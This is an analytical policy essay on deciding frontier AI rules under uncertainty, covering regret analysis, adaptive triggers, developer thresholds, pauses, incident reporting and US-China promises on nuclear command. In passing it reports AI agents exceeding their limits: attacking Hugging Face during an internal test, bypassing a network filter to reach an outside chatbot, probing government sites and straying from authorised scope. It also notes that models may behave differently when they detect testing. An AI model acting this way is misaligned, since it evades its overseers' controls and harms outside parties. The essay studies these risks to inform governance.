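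People who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect it to become an autonomous power can both cite GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest simulated network. The first group would stress that the network had no security team, and might add that AI gave novices no clear advantage in Hong and colleagues' trial. The second would stress how quickly the models had improved. Historical comparisons also lead to different conclusions about timing. If AI is like electricity, governments can learn from early accidents and write better rules afterwards, but if it is like a pandemic, every week of delay makes the problem harder to contain.

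The normal-technology case for the restriction is about misuse. Much of the burden would fall on defenders, who would lose a good tool for finding software flaws or studying disease. This is a reason to write separate rules for cybersecurity and biosecurity, since the evidence of a recent jump in danger is much stronger for hacking than for biology. The autonomous-power case is about losing control of the model. But people who hold this view also fear that AI will concentrate power, and the restriction would leave the best model with a few companies and the organisations the government approved.

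On the normal-technology view, the case for restriction would strengthen if novices with late-2026 models did much better in a new laboratory trial, or if ordinary criminals used such models to break into well-defended companies. It would weaken if anyone could download an equally capable model, because restriction would then burden honest users and stop few attackers.

It is harder to say what would reassure someone who expects AI to gain autonomous power. Long periods of good behaviour under observation would help, but they would help less if the model can tell when it is being tested. The opposite view can be just as hard to disprove, because its supporters can always reply that institutions will eventually adapt. Officials should ask each side to name a specific result that would count against its view.

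Makrehchi offers five tests of whether AI is still following a familiar pattern:

- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform
- whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether schools, courts and labour markets can adapt within years

The evidence on the first test is mixed. Cyber ability has grown faster than AISI's trends predicted, but still in the expected direction. None of the tests has a numerical threshold for failure, so two officials could apply them to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

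The two Astra models came out about eleven weeks apart. By the time researchers had recruited people, run a trial and analysed the results, the model they had tested would probably be out of date. On the normal-technology view, this delay is a nuisance, because harm also takes time to spread and officials can correct a mistake. On the autonomous-power view, there might be no decisive evidence until the disaster happens, so officials would have to rely partly on theory.

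These answers lead to two different rules. The first would expire unless the government renewed it, treat hacking and biology separately, and give defenders generous access. The second would cover the developer's own experiments and stay in force until the developer showed that it had the model under control. An official who asked experts only whether they supported "restricting access" might wrongly conclude that they agreed.

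A proposer can answer all five questions clearly and still be wrong. The questions don't require an estimate of the consequences of a mistake, or cover whether action in one field affects another. Someone considering this restriction would need to ask separately whether delaying a cyber defence tool might leave hospitals or warning systems more exposed.

### The evidence dilemma

The difficulty of getting evidence in time extends beyond this proposal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to judge. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international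 organisations, and it deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable. Some of the missing evidence may therefore become harder to collect just as governments need it most.

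In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. A later trial by Hong and colleagues found no very large effect, but this doesn't show that the companies were wrong, since they had to decide without its results.

One of the two possible mistakes is often harder to correct than the other. A government can lift a restriction, but nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This favours caution about releasing the weights of a dangerous model. It's a weaker argument for restrictions in general, because rules acquire supporters and agencies to enforce them, and some last long after the original reason for them has gone.

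A third option is to get evidence sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to the dilemma by exploring public disclosure by AI companies, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. Incident reports can supply evidence that simulations can't, as those on the Hugging Face intrusion did. But they come after the harm, so they are a poor way to learn about events that must never happen.

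### Planning for forecasts to fail

Better evidence improves forecasts, but it doesn't make long-term ones reliable. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that defence planners should assume their long-term predictions will probably be wrong. He lists several events that American planners failed to foresee in 1990, including the collapse of the Soviet Union and the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also cites a study in which Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics over 15 years. The experts' answers were little more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue.

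The United States designed its armoured vehicles expecting a war against the Soviet Union, then used them in Iraq, where roadside bombs were a much greater danger. By Danzig's account, the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could better withstand the bombs. He sees a similar weakness in biological defence. Detection systems look for a short list of known pathogens, but an attacker might use one that isn't on the list.

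Danzig wants governments to keep forecasting but depend on it less, by making decisions faster, postponing choices that can wait and buying equipment that people can adapt or replace. He also favours having several different systems, even when they cost more than one. His example from biology is a US research programme that he says showed it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. Such a programme is useful whether or not anyone has predicted the right virus.

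AISI's revision of its doubling time for cyber ability shows why shorter plans are safer. The growth a planner should expect depends on whether the old figure or the new one is right:

| Length of plan | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

A ministry that misjudges the trend can still be roughly prepared if it can install new defences in six months. If installation takes two years, the same error leaves it planning for less than a quarter of the actual growth.

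Even a government that follows Danzig's advice needs some forecast of which kinds of flexibility will be useful, because it can't keep spare equipment and staff for every possibility. His call for speed concerns buying equipment, not decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

### Scenarios

Planners can rely less on a single forecast by preparing for several possible futures. In the early 1980s, planners at the oil company Shell argued that a set of scenarios could be more revealing than one prediction, and Singapore's government later built a planning system partly on their work.

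*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a recent example, a one-day meeting held in March 2025 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office. About 30 officials, researchers and people from AI companies considered five paths for AI up to 2030, from a complete stall to systems far more capable than humans. They also varied how well people could control AI and how many developers were at the frontier. These assumptions produced five scenarios, each with possible responses. If AI stalled, governments might encourage its use and strengthen cyber defences. If uncontrollable superintelligence became possible, they would need international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it.

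Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence. The organisers chose scenarios that would reveal neglected risks, so this doesn't mean they thought superintelligence had a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. The exercise also used one overall rate of progress for AI. Planners who use a single rate could easily miss a future in which AI's hacking ability jumps while its ability in biology changes little, which is roughly what the tests found in late 2026.

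Danzig supports scenario planning but doubts that it solves the problem. He cites analysts at the RAND Corporation who consider any small set of scenarios arbitrary when the future is this complex. They use computers to generate hundreds to millions of possible futures and look for policies that do tolerably well in most of them. But these futures can differ only in the factors that the programmers thought to include.

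*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with frontier AI nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities. It recommends that analysts first imagine plausible catastrophes in detail and only then estimate their likelihood and losses. This could be a good way to explore neglected links between the three fields, such as a disease outbreak near missile bases during a crisis.

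A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because extra details may make it more convincing even though they can never make it more probable. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about a 3 per cent chance.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

A single probability can hide how little an expert knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

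A question about stars then has three reasonable answers. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star with strength 1/6, which Lohn calls "Belief". Four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, and it would close if you could see the whole die.

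Lohn suggests describing an expert's opinion with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N).

In one forecasting study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1 per cent. Lohn shows that the two groups could, in theory, see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe:

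| | Certain it will happen (C) | Certain it won't (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody asked the groups for them. If the figures were right, the groups would disagree only about how much evidence there was against a catastrophe.

The three numbers also show how much a new finding should change an opinion. Suppose researchers find modest evidence against a catastrophe, which moves one percentage point from ignorance to N. The worried group's probability falls from 25 to about 4 per cent, while the sceptical group's hardly changes. A policymaker told only "25 per cent" would not have known that modest evidence could lower the figure so much.

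Experts know less about some fields than others. Ordinary probabilities work fairly well for cyber intrusions, which are common, but less well for nuclear decisions. Lohn points out that even with an exact percentage from simulations like Payne's, experts would not know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would follow a machine's advice.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

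When officials combine experts' forecasts, the result depends on what the experts mean by the probability they don't assign to a catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15 and 20 per cent certain of one, and officials combine their opinions using a standard method called Dempster's rule. If the experts are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32 per cent. If they mean that they are 85 and 80 per cent certain it won't happen, the combined figure is about 4 per cent. An analyst who hasn't asked which they mean could report either figure.

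This approach has problems. Different rules for combining the numbers can give different and sometimes strange results, as Lohn acknowledges. Experts who have read the same articles aren't independent, so the 32 per cent in the example could be much too high. Analysts may also be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, which they have more practice with. The extra questions are probably more useful for finding out why experts disagree than for producing a better number.

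### The case for numbers

Some critics go further and would keep certain probabilities out of policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the chance of AI causing human extinction can't be estimated from experience, because nothing similar enough has happened, and that no adequate theory exists to calculate it. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* also distinguishes such estimates from the probability that a bridge will collapse, although its author generally favours putting numbers on uncertainty.

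The best argument for numerical forecasts is that they make forecasters accountable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an online summary of one such argument, points out that people can track numerical forecasts, see how they change with new evidence and find out who is usually right. An adviser who says an attack "could well happen" can claim to have been right whatever follows. If she instead gives ten independent events a 70 per cent chance each and only four happen, others have reason to doubt her forecasts, because four or fewer would happen only about 5 per cent of the time if her probabilities were accurate. Danzig's case against relying on experts also depends on numbers, because Tetlock could show how poorly the experts did only by scoring their answers.

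Forecasters can be held accountable only if the outcome is known within a reasonable time, and scoring forecasts of rare disasters could take centuries. Officials can still ask for probabilities for the assumptions behind such a forecast. In the case of the restricted model, they could ask how likely it is that a downloadable model will match it at hacking within a year, or that a new trial will find a large benefit for novices. These predictions can be scored, and the policy depends on them. For the disaster itself, it is more honest to give a range and state clearly what is unknown than to give a precise percentage.

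*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* argues that methods meant to eliminate uncertainty can make intelligence estimates less accurate and less useful, and that analysts should focus on assessing the uncertainty that remains.

### A choice between two futures

A policymaker can sometimes make a good choice without settling which view of AI is right. Suppose there are only two futures. In the slow one, dangerous abilities level off or defences keep up. In the fast one, they grow and spread quickly. The government can wait, restrict the most capable models now, or monitor them while keeping the legal powers and staff ready to restrict them at short notice. The losses below are invented and include the damage from attacks and the cost of the policy.

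| Option | Loss in slow future | Loss in fast future | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Restrict now | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Monitor, with powers ready | 8 | 35 | 15 |

An option's "regret" is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the future that actually happens. Waiting is best in the slow future and restricting in the fast one. Monitoring has a regret of 8 in the slow future and 15 in the fast one. Its maximum regret of 15 is the lowest of the three options, so a cautious government with no idea which future is coming might choose it.

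Officials who are willing to use a probability can compare average losses instead. If the fast future has probability p, the expected losses are

wait: 100p
restrict now: 30 − 10p
monitor: 8 + 27p.

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability of the fast future, is between about 11 and 59 per cent. An official who puts p at 15 per cent and one who puts it at 55 per cent disagree strongly about AI, but on these figures both should choose monitoring. If an expert can offer only a range from 15 to 55 per cent, that is therefore precise enough to make the decision.

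The losses need as much scrutiny as the probability. A health ministry that counted only biological harm would estimate a lower loss from waiting in the fast future, and might prefer to wait when the government as a whole should not. Adding an option can also change how the others rank by maximum regret. If the options include a total ban, with a loss of 200 in the slow future and 0 in the fast one, the best possible result in the fast future becomes 0. The maximum regret from monitoring then rises to 35, while that from restricting now stays at 30. Restricting now becomes the better of the two by this measure, although the losses from both are unchanged. Ranking options by expected loss avoids this flaw but requires a probability.

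### When the evidence comes late

Monitoring did well in the example because the government learned about the fast future early enough to act. If the evidence had come late, the government would have paid for monitoring and still suffered much of the damage. Suppose this raises the loss under monitoring in the fast future from 35 to 70.

| | Evidence in time | Evidence late |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring's loss in the fast future | 35 | 70 |
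| Monitoring's maximum regret | 15 | 50 |
| Option with the least maximum regret | Monitor | Restrict now |
| Chance of the fast future at which monitoring has the lowest expected loss | 11–59% | 21–31% |

Monitoring would now be the best choice only for officials who put the probability between about 21 and 31 per cent. The two officials who agreed on monitoring, at 15 and 55 per cent, would disagree again, because the first would do better to wait and the second to restrict now. If late evidence raised the loss above about 79, monitoring would not have the lowest expected loss at any probability.

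Governments usually won't know in advance whether the evidence will arrive in time. If the probability that it does is s, the average loss from monitoring in the fast future is 70 − 35s. By that average, monitoring keeps a lower maximum regret than restricting now only if s is above 57 per cent. The answer to the federation's question about timing can therefore determine the choice of policy, even when everyone agrees about the size of the danger.

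Monitoring AI models and waiting for evidence is likely to be a better policy in some fields than in others. Once a suitable test exists, officials can learn about a new model's hacking ability within days, while a biology laboratory trial with novices takes months. Monitoring may therefore be a sound policy for hacking, where the recent jump in ability is largest, and a weaker one for biology, where the current evidence is less alarming but a change might take longer to detect. Nuclear command has no public test to monitor, so a government that wants to wait for evidence must first decide what to measure.

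## Institutions that revise strategy when evidence changes

A government that chooses to monitor AI and wait for evidence still has to decide what it will do when the evidence arrives, and who will do it. Planners call this approach adaptive policy. They recognize that a strategy depends on assumptions that may be wrong, and they plan in advance how to find out if they are.

### The parts of an adaptive plan

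An adaptive plan has six parts. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A belief the strategy depends on | No downloadable AI model can break into a well-defended company |
| Signpost | An observable fact that would show the assumption failing | How often the best downloadable model captures a hardened test network |
| Trigger | The signpost value at which someone must act or reconsider | Success in 2 of 10 attempts |
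| Authority | The person or body that must respond | The head of the national cyber agency |
| Action | What they do | Order hospitals and power companies to install security updates within three days |
| Review | When someone checks the plan, including its trigger | After six months, or after any serious attack |

Governments are much better at collecting indicators than at tying them to decisions. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials measure AI carefully and nobody acts on the results. Its short guide asks governments to track a few indicators, such as how long AI can work alone and how much AI research it carries out, and to link them to decision points. But *Converging Risks* leaves open which indicators should trigger action, the hardest part of the design.

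A useful signpost has to change before the danger arrives. Successful attacks are good evidence of danger, but they come too late. The production of AI chips, which the federation also wants governments to watch, changes early but is weak evidence of any particular threat. Test results come earlier than attacks and are more specific than chip production, which is why the federation wants better methods for turning them into estimates of real risk.

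A signpost is also useless if nobody has to respond to it. OpenAI's staff received their alert in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently no rule required anyone to stop the test.

### How early a trigger has to come

A response is in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the danger arrives.

If a capability doubles every d months and the whole response takes R months, the trigger can be no higher than

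dangerous level ÷ 2^(R/d).

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4 months and a response takes 18 months, task length grows about 23-fold (2^4.5) during the response. Suppose, for illustration, that serious danger begins when a model can complete hacking tasks that would take an expert 160 hours. The government would have to start responding when models could complete tasks of about 7 hours, which might not look alarming.

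| Length of response | Latest trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Latest trigger if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1/23 of the dangerous level | 1/4.8 |
| 6 months | 1/2.8 | 1/1.7 |
| 2 months | 1/1.4 | 1/1.2 |

The formula assumes smooth growth, but the public sees capability rise in jumps when companies release new models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a network test that both of OpenAI's later Astra models completed. A trigger set at a 50% success rate would have given no warning. Counting how many steps of the attack a model completes would give more notice. Frequent testing also helps, because a government that tests every six months can detect a change six months late.

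An early trigger causes more false alarms. Suppose each doubling has an 80 per cent chance of happening on schedule. At 1/23 of the dangerous level, 4.5 doublings remain, and the chance that all of them happen on schedule is 0.8^4.5, or about 37 per cent. In the other 63 per cent of cases, the government would have acted sooner than it needed to, and the next warning might get less attention.

Splitting the response into two stages reduces this problem. Suppose passing a law, hiring experts and signing contracts takes 14 of the 18 months, and carrying out the expensive measures takes the last 4. A government that finishes the preparation early can hold back the expensive measures until capability reaches half the dangerous level. Only one doubling then remains, so on the same assumption there is an 80 per cent chance that the government will need the measures on schedule. The federation proposes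 creating a reserve corps of AI specialists, lining up experts who already have security clearance, and arranging contracts before a crisis. These steps would all shorten the final stage and would cost fairly little if the danger never came.

### Developers' thresholds

AI companies wrote the first triggers for dangerous AI capabilities as capability thresholds in their own policies, which they often revise. The Federation of American Scientists lists April 2026 versions of both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.2) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1). Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning or that it is moving a threshold that has become inconvenient, and outsiders can tell which only by comparing the versions.

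The most important revision was Anthropic's new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

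A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the danger still arises and the careful company has less influence over it. But a pause that depends on having a lead is least likely when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contained a similar exception that let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

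Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, which is evidence that a company can still hold a model back without a pledge to pause. A month later the federation recommended staged release more generally, with early access for vetted defenders such as power grid operators. It reasoned that capabilities often spread too quickly for governments to restrict them permanently.

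Staged release delays the moment when attackers get the capability, which increases the right-hand side of the timing condition. AISI found only a short lag between the leading models and the best downloadable ones, so defenders probably have only a few months to fix what they find. The federation also raises the problem of favouritism, since someone must decide who counts as a trusted defender. It wants published criteria and "sunset reviews", at which a restriction must be justified again.

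GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of an AI company's highest risk threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, the highest threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The released version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers had access to the model's full abilities.

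The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released the model but didn't stop the release. That is defensible if the safeguards work, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran many of the tests, judged its own safeguards and stood to profit from the result. OpenAI also went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months, so a regulator who began an eight-month response at High would not have finished before it reached Critical.

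### The pauses of August and September 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

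OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026) reported that the company then suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

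These pauses show that developers can stop work quickly, which many people had doubted. But each pause followed an incident, and none seems to have come from a trigger the company had set beforehand. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so it also decided when the danger had passed. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so it had lifted the pause at least in part. No independent body appears to have certified the new safeguards first.

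Competition helps explain why the pauses were short. If ability doubles every four months, a company that pauses for two weeks while its rivals carry on ends up with about 8 per cent less ability than it would have had. After a six-month pause, it has about 65 per cent less. Companies can accept a two-week pause but will rarely choose a six-month one. Two weeks may be enough to repair a sandbox, but hospitals and power companies need much longer to strengthen their networks. A company would probably pause long enough to help them only if its competitors paused too or a law required it.

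### Incident reports

Governments can't respond to incidents they don't know about, and several American states now require developers to report them. The federation regards California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as ways to gather evidence, and cautions against treating either as the final model for a national law. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York gives them 72 hours.

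A report filed at even the shortest of these deadlines would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents gained broad access in under 13 hours. The reports are more useful for preventing the next incident. The laws also take time to come into force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the faster of AISI's estimated rates, AI's cyber ability would grow about sixfold between those dates.

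*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a fuller design. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. One claim in the case might be that someone with technical skills but no security training can't use the model to find and exploit software flaws. An "incident" would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a person did find and exploit a flaw with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was harmed.

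The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency effort to contain the problem. The agency could then examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness, including those that had no incident. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where officials also collect reports of near misses.

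Ortega's proposal comes close to a complete adaptive plan, since the claims are written assumptions and a named agency has the power to act on them. But a developer writes its own claims and could make them so vague that no event would weaken them. The proposal also covers only models that are already public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so their behaviour would not have counted unless the rules also covered internal tests. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

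Counting AI incidents is a poor substitute for investigating them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites an OECD database that recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Because the database relies on news coverage, the total rises when journalists pay more attention to AI. It also mixes trivial cases with serious ones, so the total would be almost meaningless as a trigger for revising strategy.

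### Testing institutes and outside audits

Public testing institutes can tell a government what a model can do, but they have little power over its release. Britain's AISI can publish an alarming result and share it with ministers, but it cannot forbid a company to sell the model. The British government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier AI. In the United States, the federation wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to have more staff and money for fast independent tests. Some members of Congress have proposed giving it a permanent basis in law.

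The White House chose voluntary audits on 29 September 2026, when it announced an executive order and an agreement with six AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

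The companies in the accord agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, they are to announce a process for checking that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

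If the companies keep to these dates, the first reviews will come four months after the signing, which is much faster than the RAISE Act. The accord is weaker in other ways. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to legal standards and can face penalties. Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits through legislation, which could in principle supply what the accord lacks. The milestones of 3 December also don't include what happens if an auditor finds that a model is unsafe, which limits how useful the audits can be.

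### The EU's review clauses

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. The Commission can also adjust the amount of computing power at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, without new legislation. This is useful because the threshold becomes outdated when developers learn to get better performance from the same hardware.

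But a law that is easy to revise can be loosened as well as tightened. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies and regulators may have needed more time to prepare, but the delay illustrates how a review can become an opportunity for lobbying. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so even a well-run annual review would not cover nuclear command.

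### Promises about nuclear command

The US Congress partly wrote into law the human control that Presidents Biden and Xi promised in November 2024. Its defence act for 2025 states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Congress did not pass an earlier, stronger bill that would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A later government can reinterpret a statement of policy more easily than a ban on spending.

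Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in September 2026. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

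The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader than the 2024 one because it covers conventional forces, but Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons. He also described its scope inconsistently, as "any military decisions" at one point and major operations at another. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites an even looser Chinese version from Xinhua, in which Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

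These promises are worth having, but they make a weak adaptive plan because neither government can observe whether the other is keeping them. They also set a low standard because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, a person in the loop can simply approve whatever the machine recommends. The Federation would ask whether that person has enough time, information, authority and training to overrule the machine. The United States and China could each describe how their officers meet this test without revealing how their warning systems work.

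The incident channel may do more good than the promises. If an AI agent entered a Chinese military network without authorisation, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion before Beijing concluded that it was an American attack. This would help prevent the mistaken blame that Acton describes. But the channel needs staff on both sides who can answer quickly and whom the other side believes, and neither government has publicly shown that it has them.

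The wider relationship could also undermine the agreements. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal to test the recent improvement in relations. At the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. That position rules out a binding international inspection system but still allows an agreement between two countries.

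### Bodies that cover several fields

A US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, addresses different catastrophes together. It requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to assess the risks of the next 30 years and plan for them. RAND published the first assessment in 2024, covering six hazards, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

The Act gives one part of the government a reason to compare risks that usually belong to separate departments. But it is poorly suited to a fast-changing technology because it requires a new assessment only every ten years. Even at the slower of AISI's estimates, a doubling every 8 months, AI's cyber ability would double 15 times between assessments if the trend continued that long. A list of hazards can also leave out the links between them. An outbreak that causes a nuclear crisis belongs under two headings, and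 the people writing each section may expect the other section to cover it.

*Converging Risks* has a more continuous design, with five sets of measures on a foundation of government expertise. The federation wants governments to

- test AI systems and watch for early warnings
- control the technology itself, including the security of model weights
- regulate how institutions use AI in dangerous settings
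- help defenders benefit from AI before attackers do
- prepare for the failure of all these measures.

The federation compares these measures to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. The comparison is most useful when the layers fail for different reasons. If one company's test result decides whether a model is safe to release, how closely its customers are vetted and how much money hospitals receive for cyber defence, a single mistake in that result weakens all three layers.

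Some of the federation's proposals directly address links between the fields. It proposes a national centre for reporting AI incidents and near misses, where an analyst could notice that the same model had appeared in a laboratory's records and in a network intrusion. It also wants governments to share warnings, using common definitions, and to rehearse scenarios such as military escalation and attacks that use AI. The rehearsals should identify who has the legal power to act and whom to call. They would be an inexpensive way to find gaps in authority before a crisis.

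The federation says the government's expertise could sit in CAISI, the National Security Council, a federally funded research centre, the homeland security, defence and energy departments, the intelligence agencies, or some combination of these, but it doesn't decide who should be in charge.

### One central body or several linked ones

A central body could monitor all three fields, settle disputes, move money to where it was most useful and keep secrets in one place. But few people understand virology, hacking and nuclear warning well, so its staff would either depend on specialists elsewhere or make poor decisions without them. If the body misjudged a new AI model, the mistake would affect all three fields.

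A central body also takes on the priorities of whoever creates it. In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that it would include the vice-president and the Treasury secretary, which gives it the seniority to coordinate departments. But *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) describes its task as keeping the United States ahead in AI, and an official with that task has a reason to doubt any signpost that would require a restriction.

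Separate specialist bodies keep their expertise and can catch one another's errors. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear safeguards in AI models, a partnership the Federation of American Scientists cites as a success. That work depended on the agency's knowledge of which nuclear information was dangerous. But separate bodies tend to share information late, and each will defend its own budget.

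The same choice arises between countries. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, argues that governance is fragmented and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. A UN framework might give smaller countries a voice, and incidents cross borders. But many governments would have to agree before it could act, which makes the timing condition hard to meet. Direct channels between testing institutes are likely to work sooner, and the federation considers them particularly promising in the short term.

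Linked specialist bodies seem the better choice for detecting danger, with a small central office to maintain common definitions, set deadlines for sharing warnings and decide when one field's response would harm another. The office wouldn't need its own virologists, but it would need the power to instruct larger departments.

### When signals conflict

Suppose three agencies watch for the same danger. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting it in a safe year and a 20 per cent chance of missing it in a dangerous year. If their mistakes are independent, the government's chances of acting on a false alarm or missing a real danger depend heavily on how many agencies must agree before it acts.

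| Agencies that must agree | Unnecessary action in a safe year | No action in a dangerous year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% |

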